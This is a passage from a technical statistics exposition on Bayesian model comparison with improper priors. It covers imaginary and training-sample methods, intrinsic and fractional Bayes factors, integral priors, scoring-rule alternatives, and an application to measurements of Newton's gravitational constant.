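
The prior has to be flat in δ, not in θ. With a flat prior for θ, the pair −a and a gives a Bayes factor proportional to a. The pair's support for model 0 then grows without limit as a shrinks, so there is no most favourable result to start from. L. I. Pettit, another discussant, noted that the method is independent of the units only if the prior contains a particular power of σ.

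### O'Hagan's regression example

O'Hagan's main objection is that the smallest experiment is often ambiguous. Suppose each observation x_j is normal with mean βa_j and variance 1, where a_j is a known regressor value, such as a dose. Model 0 says that β = 0, and model 1 gives β the flat prior c. One imagined observation x0 is enough for a proper posterior, but it needs a regressor value a0, which can be any number except zero. The Bayes factor for it is

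B10(x0) = c √(2π) exp(x0²/2) / |a0|.

The result most favourable to model 0 is again x0 = 0, and setting B10 to 1 gives c = |a0|/√(2π). For the real data,

B10 = exp(z²/2) × |a0| / √(Σa_j²).

If a0 goes to infinity, so does c, and model 1 is certain whatever the data. If a0 goes to zero, c goes to zero and model 0 is certain. Suppose the real regressor values satisfy Σa_j² = 25, and z is 2.5 as before:

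| Imagined regressor value a0 | c | B10 | P(model 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 4.55 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 45.5 | 0.98 |

Spiegelhalter and Smith advised making |a0| as large as possible. O'Hagan objects that this makes the experiment as informative as possible about β, when a minimal experiment should presumably be as uninformative as possible. Spiegelhalter and Smith avoided the infinite limit by requiring |a0| to be at most 1, but O'Hagan sees no justification for this bound. The bound also makes the Bayes factor depend on the units of dose again. If the doses in the table are in kilograms, a bound of 1 gives B10 = 4.55, but converting them to grams and keeping the same bound gives B10 = 0.0046.

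The running example avoids this difficulty only because every observation of a mean has the regressor value 1. In a regression, one could set a0 to the root mean square of the real regressor values, which removes the units and gives exp(z²/2)/√n, the BIC again. This convention is sensible, but it depends on the design of the real experiment, and the imagined experiment was supposed to avoid that dependence.

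### Which observations count

The BIC avoids the choice of a0 by using n, but it is not always clear what n should be. Suppose that 24 of the 25 regressor values are 0 and the last is 5, so that Σa_j² is still 25. The 24 observations at zero carry no information about β, because their distribution is the same under both models. The BIC gives 4.55 if n includes them and 22.8 if it does not (n = 1).

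Pettit's example shows this in a more familiar setting. Nine measurements are spaced as one would expect in a normal sample, and a tenth, y, may be an outlier. Model 0 gives all ten the same mean, and model 1 gives the tenth its own mean. Spiegelhalter and Smith's method needs an imagined sample of three, and the result most favourable to model 0 puts the suspect value midway between the other two. At y = 3.2 the method favours the outlier model by nearly 60 to 1, roughly the level at which Pettit would start to believe in an outlier. The BIC, with n = 10, gives about 21 to 1. The gap would widen in larger samples, because the BIC's penalty grows like √n while only one observation provides information about the extra mean. The imagined experiment does better here because it accounts for how the data bear on the parameter.

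In intermediate cases, the right sample size to use is not obvious. Spitzner reanalyses the breaking strengths of two samples of yarn, one of 20 pieces and one of 12, with variances of 12 and 40. The total sample size is 32, but one version of the criterion that allows for the unequal variances uses an effective size of about 14. Choosing one size over the other changes the Bayes factor by a factor of 1.5.

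According to Raftery, the Bayes factor that Spiegelhalter and Smith proposed for tables of counts is indeterminate if any cell is zero, which is common in large tables. To avoid this, he used a standard Jeffreys prior.

### Why the value should be 1

O'Hagan also doubted the justification for setting the Bayes factor to 1, but did not pursue the point. The Bayes factor is set to 1 for the result most favourable to model 0, so every other result of the imagined experiment favours model 1. If θ is 0, half of all single observations would give a B10 of 1.26 or more, and none would give less than 1. This cannot happen with a proper prior, because B10 then averages 1 when model 0 is true.

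"Very slight support" for model 0 should therefore mean a B10 somewhat below 1, but how far below is unclear. Under the N(0, 1) prior, a single observation at 0 gives 0.71. Fixing the flat prior's constant to match this value would give c = 0.28 and B10 = 3.2 for the real data. Adrian Raftery's limit on how much one observation should show, described earlier, would allow a value as low as 1/√10, or 0.32, and B10 for the real data would then be 1.44. As the value for the imagined observation goes from 0.32 to 1, the probability of model 1 given the real data goes from 0.59 to 0.82. This range is much narrower than if c were unrestricted, but still too wide to settle whether the data provide evidence worth reporting.

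The premise fails when there are many parameters. If ten unknown means are each measured once and every measurement is exactly zero, the experiment is minimal. Yet with independent N(0, 1) priors, it favours the model in which all the means are zero by 2⁵ = 32 to 1, which is strong evidence on Kass and Raftery's scale.

The best defence of the value 1 is that it leads to the constant 0.40, which is the density of the unit-information prior at zero. The rule therefore gives nearly the same Bayes factor as that prior once there are a few dozen observations, even though it is wrong for the single observation it starts from. But this argument for the constant rests on the prior, and the imagined experiment adds little.

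### Larger or repeated imaginary samples

Spitzner keeps a proper prior and uses imagined data to reduce its influence. The method divides the ordinary Bayes factor by the Bayes factor for "neutral" data of the same sample size, which should favour neither model. To decide what is neutral, Spitzner uses the unit-information prior. With 25 observations and an N(0, 1) prior, a sample mean of 0.37 is neutral. For a normal prior with standard deviation τ, the rule has the effect of multiplying B10 by τ:

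| Prior standard deviation τ | Ordinary B10 | B10 relative to neutral data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.49 | 2.75 |
| 1 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 4.55 |
| 100 | 0.046 | 4.55 |

The limit for a very wide prior is the BIC. The arithmetic is the same as in Dellaportas and colleagues' adjustment of the prior odds, so the imagined data give a new reason for that adjustment but do not change the result. Spitzner intends the method for analysts who have only a rough idea of the prior's scale. For them, it removes the penalty for choosing a prior that is too wide.

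One can also average over many imagined samples instead of choosing one. Berger and Pericchi describe one such method, expected posterior priors. For each imaginary training sample, the analyst computes the posterior from the improper prior, in which c cancels, and then uses the average of these posteriors as the prior. In the running example, an imaginary observation from model 0 has an N(0, 1) distribution, and the flat prior gives a posterior centered on that observation with variance 1. Averaging these posteriors gives an N(0, 2) prior and B10 = 3.0. No one has to decide what the Bayes factor should be for any particular result, but the answer depends on the distribution of the imaginary data. *On integral priors for multiple comparison in Bayesian model selection* (2024) develops a related approach that simulates imaginary training samples for all the models and draws parameter values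 from the corresponding posteriors. It works for both nested and non-nested models.

Berger and Pericchi call Spiegelhalter and Smith's reasoning an "extrinsic argument" and mention a generalisation of it by Jayanta Ghosh and Tapas Samanta. *Nonsubjective Bayes testing* (Ghosh and Samanta, 2002) derives several default methods in a unified way. It concludes that, qualitatively, each method differs from the noninformative-prior Bayes factor by at most the equivalent of some fixed number of observations. The formula at the start of this section fits this description, since it divides the flat-prior Bayes factor by that of one imagined observation. Methods that use real observations for the same purpose divide by a similar factor. In a sample of 25 the difference need not be small. An imagined observation at 2 instead of 0 would change B10 by a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and in O'Hagan's regression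 a single imagined observation can change it by any factor.

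## Using part of the data to make the priors proper

An imagined observation can fix the constant, but the analyst has to choose the observation and decide what evidence it should provide. Real data can also fix the constant. The analyst sets aside a small part of the data, called the training sample, and uses it to turn each model's improper prior into a proper posterior. These posteriors then serve as the priors for comparing the models on the rest of the data.

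### The partial Bayes factor

Split the data x into a training sample y and the rest. Under either model, the posterior after y is proportional to p(y | θ) h(θ), and the constant cancels as it does in any estimation problem. Averaging the likelihood of the remaining data over this posterior gives

m(rest | y) = ∫ p(x | θ) h(θ) dθ / ∫ p(y | θ) h(θ) dθ.

The ratio of model 1's value to model 0's is the partial Bayes factor, B10(rest | y). It is linked to the Bayes factors computed directly from the improper priors by

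B10(x) = B10(y) × B10(rest | y).

B10(x) and B10(y) each contain the factor c1/c0 once, so dividing one by the other cancels it. O'Hagan traces the idea to Lempers, who in 1971 used half of the data for training.

In the running example one observation is enough to make the flat prior proper. The flat prior gives B10(x) = 11.4c for all 25 observations and B10(y) = c √(2π) exp(y²/2) for the training observation. Dividing,

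B10(rest | y) = 11.4 × exp(−y²/2)/√(2π) = 4.55 × exp(−y²/2).

The implied constant is the factor that multiplies 11.4, which is the standard normal density at the training observation y. It is 0.40 if y = 0 and 0.054 if y = 2. A change of units does not affect the result, because it multiplies B10(x) and B10(y) by the same factor. O'Hagan's regression problem also becomes less awkward, because a real observation comes with its own regressor value and nobody has to invent one.

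Data used for training do not count as evidence about the models, which is a reason to keep the training sample as small as possible. But with a small sample, the result depends heavily on which observations are in it.

### Averaging over all the training samples

Berger and Pericchi avoid choosing a single training sample by computing the partial Bayes factor for every minimal training sample and averaging the results. They call the average an intrinsic Bayes factor. It can be an arithmetic mean, a geometric mean or a median, and these give different answers. The table assumes that the 25 observations are spread like typical normal data with mean 0.5 and variance 1.

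| Average of the 25 partial Bayes factors | B10 | Implied constant | P(model 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3.02 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Median | 3.40 | 0.30 | 0.77 |
| Geometric | 2.44 | 0.21 | 0.71 |

Taking the arithmetic mean of B10 leads to a different conclusion from taking the arithmetic mean of its inverse, B01. Suppose one of the observations is an outlier at 3.5. As the training observation, it gives B10 = 0.01, which hardly affects the mean of the 25 values of B10. But it also gives B01 = 100, which alone adds 4 to the mean of the 25 values of B01. The mean of B10 favours model 1 by about 3 to 1, while the mean of B01 favours model 0 by more than 4 to 1. Berger and Pericchi therefore put the more complex model in the numerator before averaging. This works for nested models, but when neither model contains the other, it may be unclear which is more complex. Berger and Pericchi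 recommend the median for analysts who want a single default tool.

The arithmetic version has a property that Berger and Pericchi value more than any other. When the sample is large, it agrees with an ordinary Bayes factor under a particular proper prior, which they call the intrinsic prior. In the running example this prior is easy to find. If the true mean is θ, the average of the standard normal density over many observations approaches

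∫ φ(y) φ(y − θ) dy = exp(−θ²/4) / √(4π),

where φ is the standard normal density. The right-hand side is the density at θ of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2. The arithmetic intrinsic Bayes factor therefore behaves like a flat prior whose constant is the N(0, 2) density at the estimate, and that is nearly the same as using N(0, 2) itself. The exact Bayes factor under this prior is 3.00, against 3.02 in the table. It is also the prior that came out of averaging over imaginary observations in the previous section, because the integral is the same.

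Berger and Pericchi judge every default method by whether it corresponds, at least approximately, to a real Bayes factor with a sensible prior. By this standard the geometric mean is less attractive. The same calculation gives 0.61 times the N(0, 1) density, so using it is like removing 39% of model 1's prior probability. For the median, Berger and Pericchi report 1.26 times N(0, 1), a bias of 26% towards model 1. That figure seems to be the reciprocal of the correct one. If θ = 0, the median of exp(−y²/2) is 0.80, so the median leans towards model 0. Either way, the bias is small compared with the other disagreements in this subject.

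The intrinsic prior is more impressive when the variance is unknown and the minimal training sample has two observations. Starting from 1/σ in model 0 and 1/σ² in model 1, Berger and Pericchi obtain a proper prior for the effect δ = θ/σ that never differs by more than 15% from the Cauchy distribution Jeffreys chose. For t = 2.5 and n = 25, an approximate formula in *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* gives B10 = 2.25, and Jeffreys's prior gives 2.27. Jeffreys had to pick the scale of 1 by convention, whereas here it follows from using two observations for training. This gives readers a reason they can examine, though it doesn't prove that 1 is right.

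O'Hagan calls the intrinsic prior's agreement with the arithmetic average an "interesting curiosity" and thinks it dangerous to treat the prior as a reasonable account of anybody's beliefs. He also finds geometric averaging much more natural for Bayes factors. His warning about beliefs is fair, since no scientist was asked about θ. But a scientist can judge whether N(0, 2) is absurd for the problem at hand, which is hard to do with an arbitrary constant.

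### Raising the likelihood to a power

O'Hagan's own method avoids choosing or averaging training samples. If the training sample contains a fraction b of the observations and both parts are large, its likelihood is roughly the full likelihood raised to the power b. O'Hagan uses this power in place of a training sample, even when the data set is small. For each model one computes

q = ∫ p(x | θ) h(θ) dθ / ∫ p(x | θ)^b h(θ) dθ,

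in which the constant cancels. The fractional Bayes factor is the ratio of q under model 1 to q under model 0.

In the running example the likelihood is K exp(−n(θ − x̄)²/2). With the flat prior, its integral is K √(2π/n), and the integral of its b-th power is K^b √(2π/(bn)). Dividing gives q = K^(1−b) √b for model 1. Model 0 has no parameter to integrate over, so q is just the likelihood at θ = 0 raised to the power 1 − b, which is K^(1−b) exp(−(1 − b)z²/2). Hence

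B10 = √b × exp((1 − b)z²/2).

At b = 1/25 this is 0.2 × e³ = 4.02, the same as the partial Bayes factor from a single training observation of exactly 0.5, the sample mean. O'Hagan says in his reply to the discussion that the method in effect uses a typical training sample that matches the rest of the data perfectly. Real training observations match less well, so every average in the table above is lower than 4.02.

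The fraction b still needs a value. O'Hagan proposes three rules, where m0 is the size of the minimal training sample:

| Rule for b | When to use it | b at n = 25 | B10 | Variance of the equivalent normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m0/n | Robustness is no concern | 0.04 | 4.02 | 0.96 |
| max(m0, ln n)/n | Intermediate | 0.13 | 5.46 | 0.27 |
| max(m0, √n)/n | Robustness is a serious concern | 0.20 | 5.45 | 0.16 |

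The last column comes from an observation by James Berger and Julia Mortera in the discussion of the paper. The fractional Bayes factor for a normal mean equals the ordinary Bayes factor under a normal prior centred on the null with variance (1/b − 1)/n, so choosing b amounts to choosing the prior variance. With b = 1/n the variance is 1 − 1/n, which stays close to 1 as n grows. Under the square-root rule the variance shrinks as the data accumulate. At n = 10,000 it is about 0.01, so the prior puts θ within 0.2 of zero with probability 0.95. A prior opinion about θ should not depend on how many measurements the experimenter took. Berger and Mortera call the rules other than m0/n "some type of ad hoc non-Bayesianism", and note that O'Hagan's own examples always use b = m0/n.

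The shrinking variance also makes it harder to support a true null. If the sample mean is zero, B10 = √b. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of model 0 then requires 100 observations with b = 1/n and 10,000 with b = 1/√n.

O'Hagan uses a larger b to protect against a badly specified prior. He replaces the flat prior with h(θ) = e^θ, which gives much more weight to large values and is one of the priors that the weaker form of shift invariance allows. The change divides B10 by exp((1 − b)/(2bn)). In the running example this lowers the fractional Bayes factor from 4.02 to 2.49 when b = 1/25, but only from 5.45 to 5.03 when b = 0.2. A larger b therefore does protect against a bad prior, but the answer now depends on b, and for a normal mean that dependence is the old sensitivity to the prior variance.

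O'Hagan concedes that the method may seem only to replace an arbitrary ratio of constants with an arbitrary b, but argues that this would still be progress. The ratio c1/c0 can give any Bayes factor from 0 to ∞. Restricting b to values between m0/n and 1 keeps the Bayes factor within bounds, and O'Hagan expects that it will almost always lie on one side of 1.

For the 25 observations the bounds are 1 and 5.5, so every permitted b favours model 1 or is neutral. The second part of the claim is too optimistic, though. With n = 25, the Bayes factor crosses 1 within the permitted range of b whenever |z| is between 1 and 1.83. At z = 1.5 it is 0.59 with b = 0.04 and 1.10 with b = 0.2. If model 0 is true, a quarter of all samples fall in this region, although the evidence in them is weak in either direction. Requiring b to be at least 1/25 is the same as ruling out normal priors with a variance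 above 0.96, so the method excludes the wide priors that could push the answer towards the null.

### Sufficiency and sequential updating

The partial Bayes factor with one fixed training sample is a genuine Bayes factor. Ignoring the training data when comparing the models wastes information, but O'Hagan does not think it is incoherent, as long as nobody picks the training sample to get a particular answer. Problems arise from attempts to remove the dependence on how the data are split.

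One requirement is that the answer should depend only on the sufficient statistics, the summaries that contain everything the data can tell us about the parameters. In the running example this is the sample mean, since both models fix the variance at 1. The fractional Bayes factor meets the requirement. The geometric intrinsic Bayes factor is

B10 = exp((24x̄² − V)/2) / 5,

where V is the average squared deviation from the sample mean. If V is 1, this gives 2.44. If V is 4, it gives 0.54 and favours model 0, although the sample mean is still 0.5. O'Hagan objects that greater variability should not favour the simpler model.

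Berger and Pericchi reply that if V is 4, most statisticians would begin to doubt that the variance is 1. Suppose that the true mean is 0 and the true standard deviation is 2, so that both models are wrong but model 0 is closer. With 25 observations and b = 1/25, the fractional Bayes factor favors model 1 in about 36% of samples, compared with 7% when the standard deviation is 1. The geometric version favors model 1 in about 18% of samples when the standard deviation is 2. Their reply is partly convincing, but the better remedy is surely to treat the variance as unknown in both models, as Jeffreys did. To get strict sufficiency, Berger and Pericchi suggest averaging the intrinsic Bayes factor over all data sets with the same sufficient statistics. They have been reluctant to do this because it would lose the protection against wrong models.

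Another requirement is that updating the old answer with new data should give the same result as analyzing all the data at once. Suppose 25 more observations arrive with a mean of 0.1, so that all 50 have a mean of 0.3. Multiplying the earlier fractional Bayes factor of 4.02 by the ordinary Bayes factor for the new data given the old, which is 0.295, gives 1.18. Computing the fractional Bayes factor from all 50 observations with b = 1/50 gives 1.28. The discrepancy is small here, but under the square-root rule the two answers are 1.61 and 2.60. Intrinsic Bayes factors have the same defect, since every new observation is also a new training sample. O'Hagan calls the difficulty with sequential use the only real drawback of these methods.

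Luis Pericchi pointed out in the discussion that using the intrinsic prior directly avoids all of these problems. An ordinary Bayes factor under N(0, 2) depends only on the sample mean, updates correctly and is not affected by an outlying training sample. The training samples then serve only to suggest the prior, and the analyst can discard them before looking at the data.

### Lauritzen's contingency table

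Steffen Lauritzen raised a harder problem for b, using a two-way table of counts. Model 0 says that rows and columns are independent, and model 1 allows any set of cell probabilities. Lauritzen used improper priors proportional to the product of the reciprocals of the probabilities, which give the fractional Bayes factor a closed form in gamma functions. For a table of 60 people with 20 and 10 in the first row and 10 and 20 in the second, a classical test of independence gives a p-value of about 0.01.

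| b | B10 | P(model 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.01 | 1.25 | 0.55 |
| 1/15 | 5.04 | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 6.38 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 3.81 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 |

For a table with I rows and J columns, B10 shrinks in proportion to b^((I−1)(J−1)) as b goes to zero, so it falls extremely fast in a large table. Lauritzen said this "gives great possibilities for manipulation".

O'Hagan's bounds would exclude the top two rows, but only if we know the minimal training sample and the sample size. Lauritzen argued that sample size is a fragile concept here. If we count people, n = 60 and the minimal sample is one person in each of the four cells, so b = 4/60 = 1/15. If we instead treat the counts as Poisson variables with a random total, the whole table is a single observation, so n and m0 are both 1 and b = 1. The formula for the Bayes factor is the same in both cases, but it gives 5.04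 when b = 1/15 and 1 for every possible table when b = 1.

Empty cells, which are common in large, sparse tables, cause another difficulty because the gamma function is infinite at zero. Replacing the formula with its limit multiplies the Bayes factor by b for every empty cell, so with b = 1/15 each one divides it by 15.

O'Hagan accepted most of this. He gave the simpler example of a coin with the improper prior 1/(p(1 − p)), which becomes proper only after at least one head and one tail. No fixed number of tosses guarantees both, so the size of the minimal training sample is unclear. He concluded that discrete data need "separate and careful consideration" for all methods based on training samples.

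### Models for which a single fraction is not enough

A power of the likelihood can also be a poor substitute for a smaller sample when the data are continuous. Berger and Pericchi consider observations that follow an exponential distribution starting at an unknown threshold θ. Model 0 fixes the threshold at θ0, and model 1 lets it be any larger value. The likelihood is zero when θ exceeds the smallest observation. Raising zero to a power still gives zero, so any fraction of the likelihood contains the whole of this constraint. The fractional Bayes factor therefore favours model 1 for every data set and every b below 1. The intrinsic Bayes factor works because most single observations put only a mild limit on θ.

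In another example, n objects are each measured twice. Each object has its own unknown mean, all measurements share a variance, and the question is whether this variance equals a given value. The data contain little information about each mean but a lot about the variance. The fractional Bayes factor does not exist for b of one half or less, and for larger b its support for the wrong model can grow without limit as n grows. Berger and Pericchi fix this by raising the part of the likelihood that concerns the means and the part that concerns the variance to different powers. They know of no general rule for dividing up a likelihood in this way. Walter Gilks had already asked O'Hagan about this for hierarchical models, where the data enter at several levels.

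A training sample sometimes makes no difference to the Bayes factor. For the normal, Laplace and Cauchy models compared earlier, no single observation favours one model over another, so every intrinsic Bayes factor equals the ordinary one and the posterior probabilities stay at 0.18, 0.48 and 0.34. The fractional Bayes factor with b = 1/8 still uses an eighth of the likelihood for training, which changes the probabilities to 0.27, 0.49 and 0.24.

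Both methods fail for mixture models. Suppose each observation comes either from a standard normal distribution or from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ. There is always some chance that none of the observations came from the second distribution, so the likelihood does not go to zero as μ goes to infinity. A flat prior for μ then gives an infinite marginal likelihood for every sample, so no training sample, however large, makes the prior proper.

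### Integral priors for several models

When more than two models are compared, the Bayes factors should be consistent with each other, so that the product of B10 and B21 is B20. Fractional Bayes factors satisfy this when all models use the same b, because each is a ratio of two models' q values. Bayes factors averaged over training samples generally do not. For linear models, Berger and Pericchi avoid the problem by comparing every model with the largest one and taking ratios of the resulting Bayes factors.

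*On integral priors for multiple comparison in Bayesian model selection* instead constructs a proper or improper prior for each model, after which ordinary Bayes factors are consistent automatically. For two models, the priors π0 and π1 must satisfy a pair of equations:

π0(θ0) = ∫ p0(θ0 | y) m1(y) dy

π1(θ1) = ∫ p1(θ1 | y) m0(y) dy

Here y is an imaginary minimal training sample, p0 and p1 are the posteriors given y under the original improper priors, and m0 and m1 are the marginal densities of y under the new priors. Each model's new prior is thus its posterior averaged over training samples drawn from the other model's marginal density.

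In the running example, model 0 predicts an N(0, 1) observation, so the second equation gives N(0, 2) again and B10 = 3.0. For two models that each have an unknown location, flat priors solve the equations. If model 1 has the flat prior c1, it gives every imaginary observation the density c1, and averaging model 0's posteriors with this weight produces a flat prior with the same constant. The two constants must therefore be equal, which agrees with the group argument given earlier but is derived here without using groups.

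Simulation can solve the equations when no formula does. One draws a training sample from model 0 at the current parameter value, then a parameter of model 1 from its posterior given that sample, then a new training sample from model 1, and so on, alternating between the models. The long-run distribution of the simulated parameters gives the priors. With improper priors, this chain may have no proper long-run distribution. The extension to several models adds an artificial copy of each model with a bounded parameter space, which guarantees that the priors exist, but the analyst must choose the bounds.

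### The largest value any average can take

Partial Bayes factors can be averaged in several ways, and *Bounds on Intrinsic Bayes Factors and Least Favorable Intrinsic Priors* gives an upper bound on B10 that holds for all of them. No average, whether arithmetic, geometric, harmonic or a median, can exceed the largest partial Bayes factor, so the largest over all conceivable training samples is an upper bound.

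For the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, the extreme training observation is 0, and the bound is exp(z²/2)/√n = 4.55, the same as Spiegelhalter and Smith's answer in the previous section. They treated the extreme observation as a neutral reference point, but here it gives the strongest evidence against model 0 that the method can give. With equal prior odds, no intrinsic Bayes factor can lower the posterior probability of model 0 below 0.18 for these data, even though the p-value is 0.012.

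The paper also uses the extreme observation to obtain priors. Updating the flat prior on an observation of 0 gives N(0, 1), which the paper calls the "least favorable" prior, and B10 = 3.96. The name is a little misleading, because an imagined observation of 0.5 gives N(0.5, 1) and B10 = 4.46, which is less favourable to the null. The paper's choice instead maximises the factor that multiplies the flat-prior result.

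The bound applies only to minimal training samples. Five training observations with a mean of zero would give a partial Bayes factor of 10.2, and the fractional Bayes factor with b = 0.2 is 5.45, both above the bound of 4.55. The bound also depends on the starting improper priors. When the paper compares the means of several groups with an unknown common variance, the bound is informative under two versions of the Jeffreys prior but useless under the reference prior, a third common default. Under the reference prior, some imagined samples favour the null without limit, which was also the problem with Spiegelhalter and Smith's method.

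The bound is tighter in some problems than in others. In a data set from 1905, ten patients took two sleeping drugs, and the difference between the drugs has t = 4.06. The paper's bound is B10 = 82, and its approximation to the intrinsic Bayes factor is 19. Both are evidence that the drugs differ, but reporting the bound as the evidence would overstate it more than fourfold.

### An application to the gravitational constant

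Physicists have measured Newton's gravitational constant G many times, and the results differ by much more than their quoted uncertainties can explain. Metrologists call the unexplained variation dark uncertainty. Bodnar and Eriksson (2021), in *Bayesian model selection*, use intrinsic Bayes factors to compare two ways of allowing for it.

The location-scale model multiplies all the quoted variances by the same unknown factor τ². It corresponds to the Birge ratio method, which was used for G in 2018 by the international committee that recommends values of the physical constants. The random effects model, which is common in medical meta-analysis, adds the same unknown variance τ² to each quoted variance. Multiplying changes the variances of the least precise measurements most in absolute terms, whereas adding changes those of the most precise measurements most in relative terms. Neither model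 is a special case of the other.

Both models share the mean, which has a flat prior, but τ is a pure multiplier in one model and an additional spread in the other, so its improper priors introduce two unrelated constants. Two measurements are enough to make the priors of both models proper. The 16 measurements of G form 120 possible pairs, and Bodnar and Eriksson calculate a partial Bayes factor for each. Because the models have the same number of parameters, neither is the obvious choice for the numerator. Bodnar and Eriksson therefore average the logarithms of the partial Bayes factors, which treats the models symmetrically and amounts to taking a geometric mean.

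The Bayes factor favours the random effects model for 13 of the 120 pairs. The mean logarithm of the Bayes factor for random effects is −0.68 and the median is −0.88, which correspond to odds of 2.0 and 2.4 to 1 for the location-scale model. If the two models have equal prior probabilities, the location-scale model has a posterior probability of 0.66 using the mean or 0.71 using the median. Bodnar and Eriksson conclude that the data support the Birge ratio method.

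The direction of the result is clear, but the evidence is weak. Bodnar and Eriksson call the share of pairs that favour random effects, 0.108, an "empirical probability", and a reader could easily mistake it for the probability of that model, which is about 0.3. The 120 pairs also don't give independent results, because every partial Bayes factor contains the same B(x) for all 16 measurements and only the correction for the training pair differs.

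Their simulations also suggest some caution. With 10 measurements, the method identifies the location-scale model in roughly 70% to 80% of the data sets that come from it. With 5 uncorrelated measurements, it tends to choose random effects whichever model is true. Wrongly choosing random effects is the less serious mistake. In an earlier study that Bodnar and Eriksson cite, intervals for the mean from the random effects model still covered the true value about 95% of the time when the location-scale model was correct, while coverage by the location-scale intervals fell far short when the random effects model was correct. Someone who mainly wants a trustworthy interval for G could reasonably use the random effects model despite odds of 2 to 1 against it.

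## Comparing models by rules in which the constant does not appear

The methods described so far keep the Bayes factor and either choose a value of c or substitute something for it. Other statisticians replace the Bayes factor with a quantity that never contains c. These quantities are not designed to measure how probable each model is, and most give no posterior model probability.

The marginal likelihood of the 25 observations is a product of one-step predictions:

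m(x) = p(x1) × p(x2 | x1) × … × p(x25 | x1, …, x24).

Under the flat prior, the first factor is ∫ c φ(x1 − θ) dθ = c, where φ is the standard normal density. Every later factor comes from a proper posterior, in which c has already cancelled. The arbitrary constant therefore enters only through model 1's "prediction" of the first observation, and a rule can remove it by scoring that prediction differently or by leaving it out.

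### Scores that ignore constant factors

A scoring rule gives a forecast a penalty once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the distribution they really believe. The logarithmic score, −log q(x), is proper, and the logarithm of a Bayes factor is the difference between the two models' logarithmic scores. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, keep this comparison and change the score. Their main choice is a rule that Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005. For one observation it is

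S = 2 (log q)″ + ((log q)′)²,

and lower values are better. Multiplying q by c does not change the score, because

d/dx log(c q(x)) = d/dx [log c + log q(x)] = d/dx log q(x).

The score therefore exists even when q has infinite mass. With several observations, the score sums the second derivatives and the squared first derivatives over all of them.

In the running example, model 0 scores Σx² − 2n, and model 1 with the flat prior scores Σ(x − x̄)² − 2(n − 1). The difference is

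S0 − S1 = z² − 2 = 4.25,

which favours model 1. Wide proper priors cause no trouble either. The difference is 4.32 under an N(0, 1) prior and 4.25 under an N(0, 10⁶) prior, while B10 falls from 3.96 to 0.0046.

This version favours model 1 whenever |z| exceeds 1.41, at every sample size. That is the same rule as Akaike's criterion, and it picks model 1 in 16% of samples when model 0 is true, however large they are. Dawid and Musio therefore recommend scoring each observation given the earlier ones and adding the scores, which they call the prequential score. Model 1's flat prediction of the first observation then gets a score of 0. If the sample variance is 1, the difference, averaged over all orders of the data, is

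S0 − S1 = z² − 1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) = 1.43.

The sum in brackets grows like ln n, so the comparison eventually favours a true null. Dawid and Musio show that, under suitable conditions, the model with the lowest prequential score is the right one with probability tending to 1, for almost every parameter value. Shao, Jacob and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian model comparison with the Hyvärinen score*, prove consistency for non-nested models under strong regularity assumptions, but offer only qualitative insights for nested ones. They also estimate the score by simulation for models whose likelihood has no usable formula.

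The prequential score depends on the order of the observations. Among normal samples with z = 2.5, the difference varies around 1.43 with a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is occasionally enough to reverse the choice. The two versions of the score also lead to different choices when |z| is between 1.41 and about 2.19.

### Why the score gives no probability

Treating 4.25 as twice the logarithm of a Bayes factor would give a Bayes factor of 8.4, but this value depends on the units of the data. If the data are lengths, the Hyvärinen score is measured in one over length squared, so changing from metres to centimetres turns 4.25 into 0.000425 and the "Bayes factor" into 1.0002. The sign stays the same. For this reason, Dawid and Musio (2015), in *Rejoinder to "Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules"*, were "a little dubious" about a pseudo-Bayes factor based on such scores,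 which two discussants had proposed.

Other discussants asked why the dividing line should be a difference of zero. Dawid and Musio answer that it seems natural to choose the model that has predicted best so far. The consistency results would still hold with any other fixed cut-off, and they leave open how a cut-off might reflect prior probabilities. The method therefore identifies the model that predicted better but does not measure how strongly the data support it. This may be enough for a researcher who only has to pick a model.

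Many scores ignore the arbitrary constant, and they can disagree. Taking logarithms of the data before scoring them also generally changes the comparison, and Dawid and Musio have no definitive advice on which transformation to use. Grazian, Masiani and Robert (2015) note in *A discussion of "Bayesian model selection based on proper scoring rules"* that the Hyvärinen score fails for the Laplace distribution, whose density has a corner. This score therefore could not have been used for the earlier comparison of normal, Laplace and Cauchy models. Probabilities of counts cannot be differentiated with respect to the data, so counts need a different family of scores, which *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (2017) applies to model selection. The Hyvärinen score also seems more sensitive to outliers than the logarithmic score, and Dawid and Musio accept that protecting against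 outliers may conflict with removing the constant.

Scoring rules can also produce priors. Leisen, Villa and Walker (2017), in *On a Class of Objective Priors from Scoring Rules*, combine the logarithmic and Hyvärinen scores and look for priors that have the same score at every parameter value. The resulting class includes proper priors, which give ordinary Bayes factors and model probabilities. But the class contains more than one prior, so the analyst still has to choose one, and the choice still affects the Bayes factor.

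### Choosing a model for prediction

Adrian Smith, seconding the vote of thanks for O'Hagan's paper, asked what a Bayes factor is for if nobody believes that either model is true. Suppose an analyst must choose one of two models to predict the next observation. Each model supplies a predictive density, but the analyst's real beliefs are a third distribution that nobody has written down. If a prediction is scored by the logarithm of the density it gave to the outcome, the analyst should choose the model with the higher expected score under those beliefs.

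Smith estimates this expectation from the data. The analyst leaves out one observation, predicts it from the others under each model, and divides its predictive density under model 1 by that under model 2. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios over all observations gives the logarithm of their geometric mean, and the analyst chooses model 1 if the geometric mean is above 1. Each prediction uses a proper posterior, so c cancels. The method does not assign prior or posterior probabilities to the models.

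This is leave-one-out cross-validation with a logarithmic score. In the running example, with sample variance 1, the 25 density ratios have a geometric mean of 1.09, so model 1 gives a left-out observation a density about 9% higher on average than model 0 does. The product of the ratios is 8.3. Statisticians call this product a pseudo-Bayes factor, but it is not the odds between the models.

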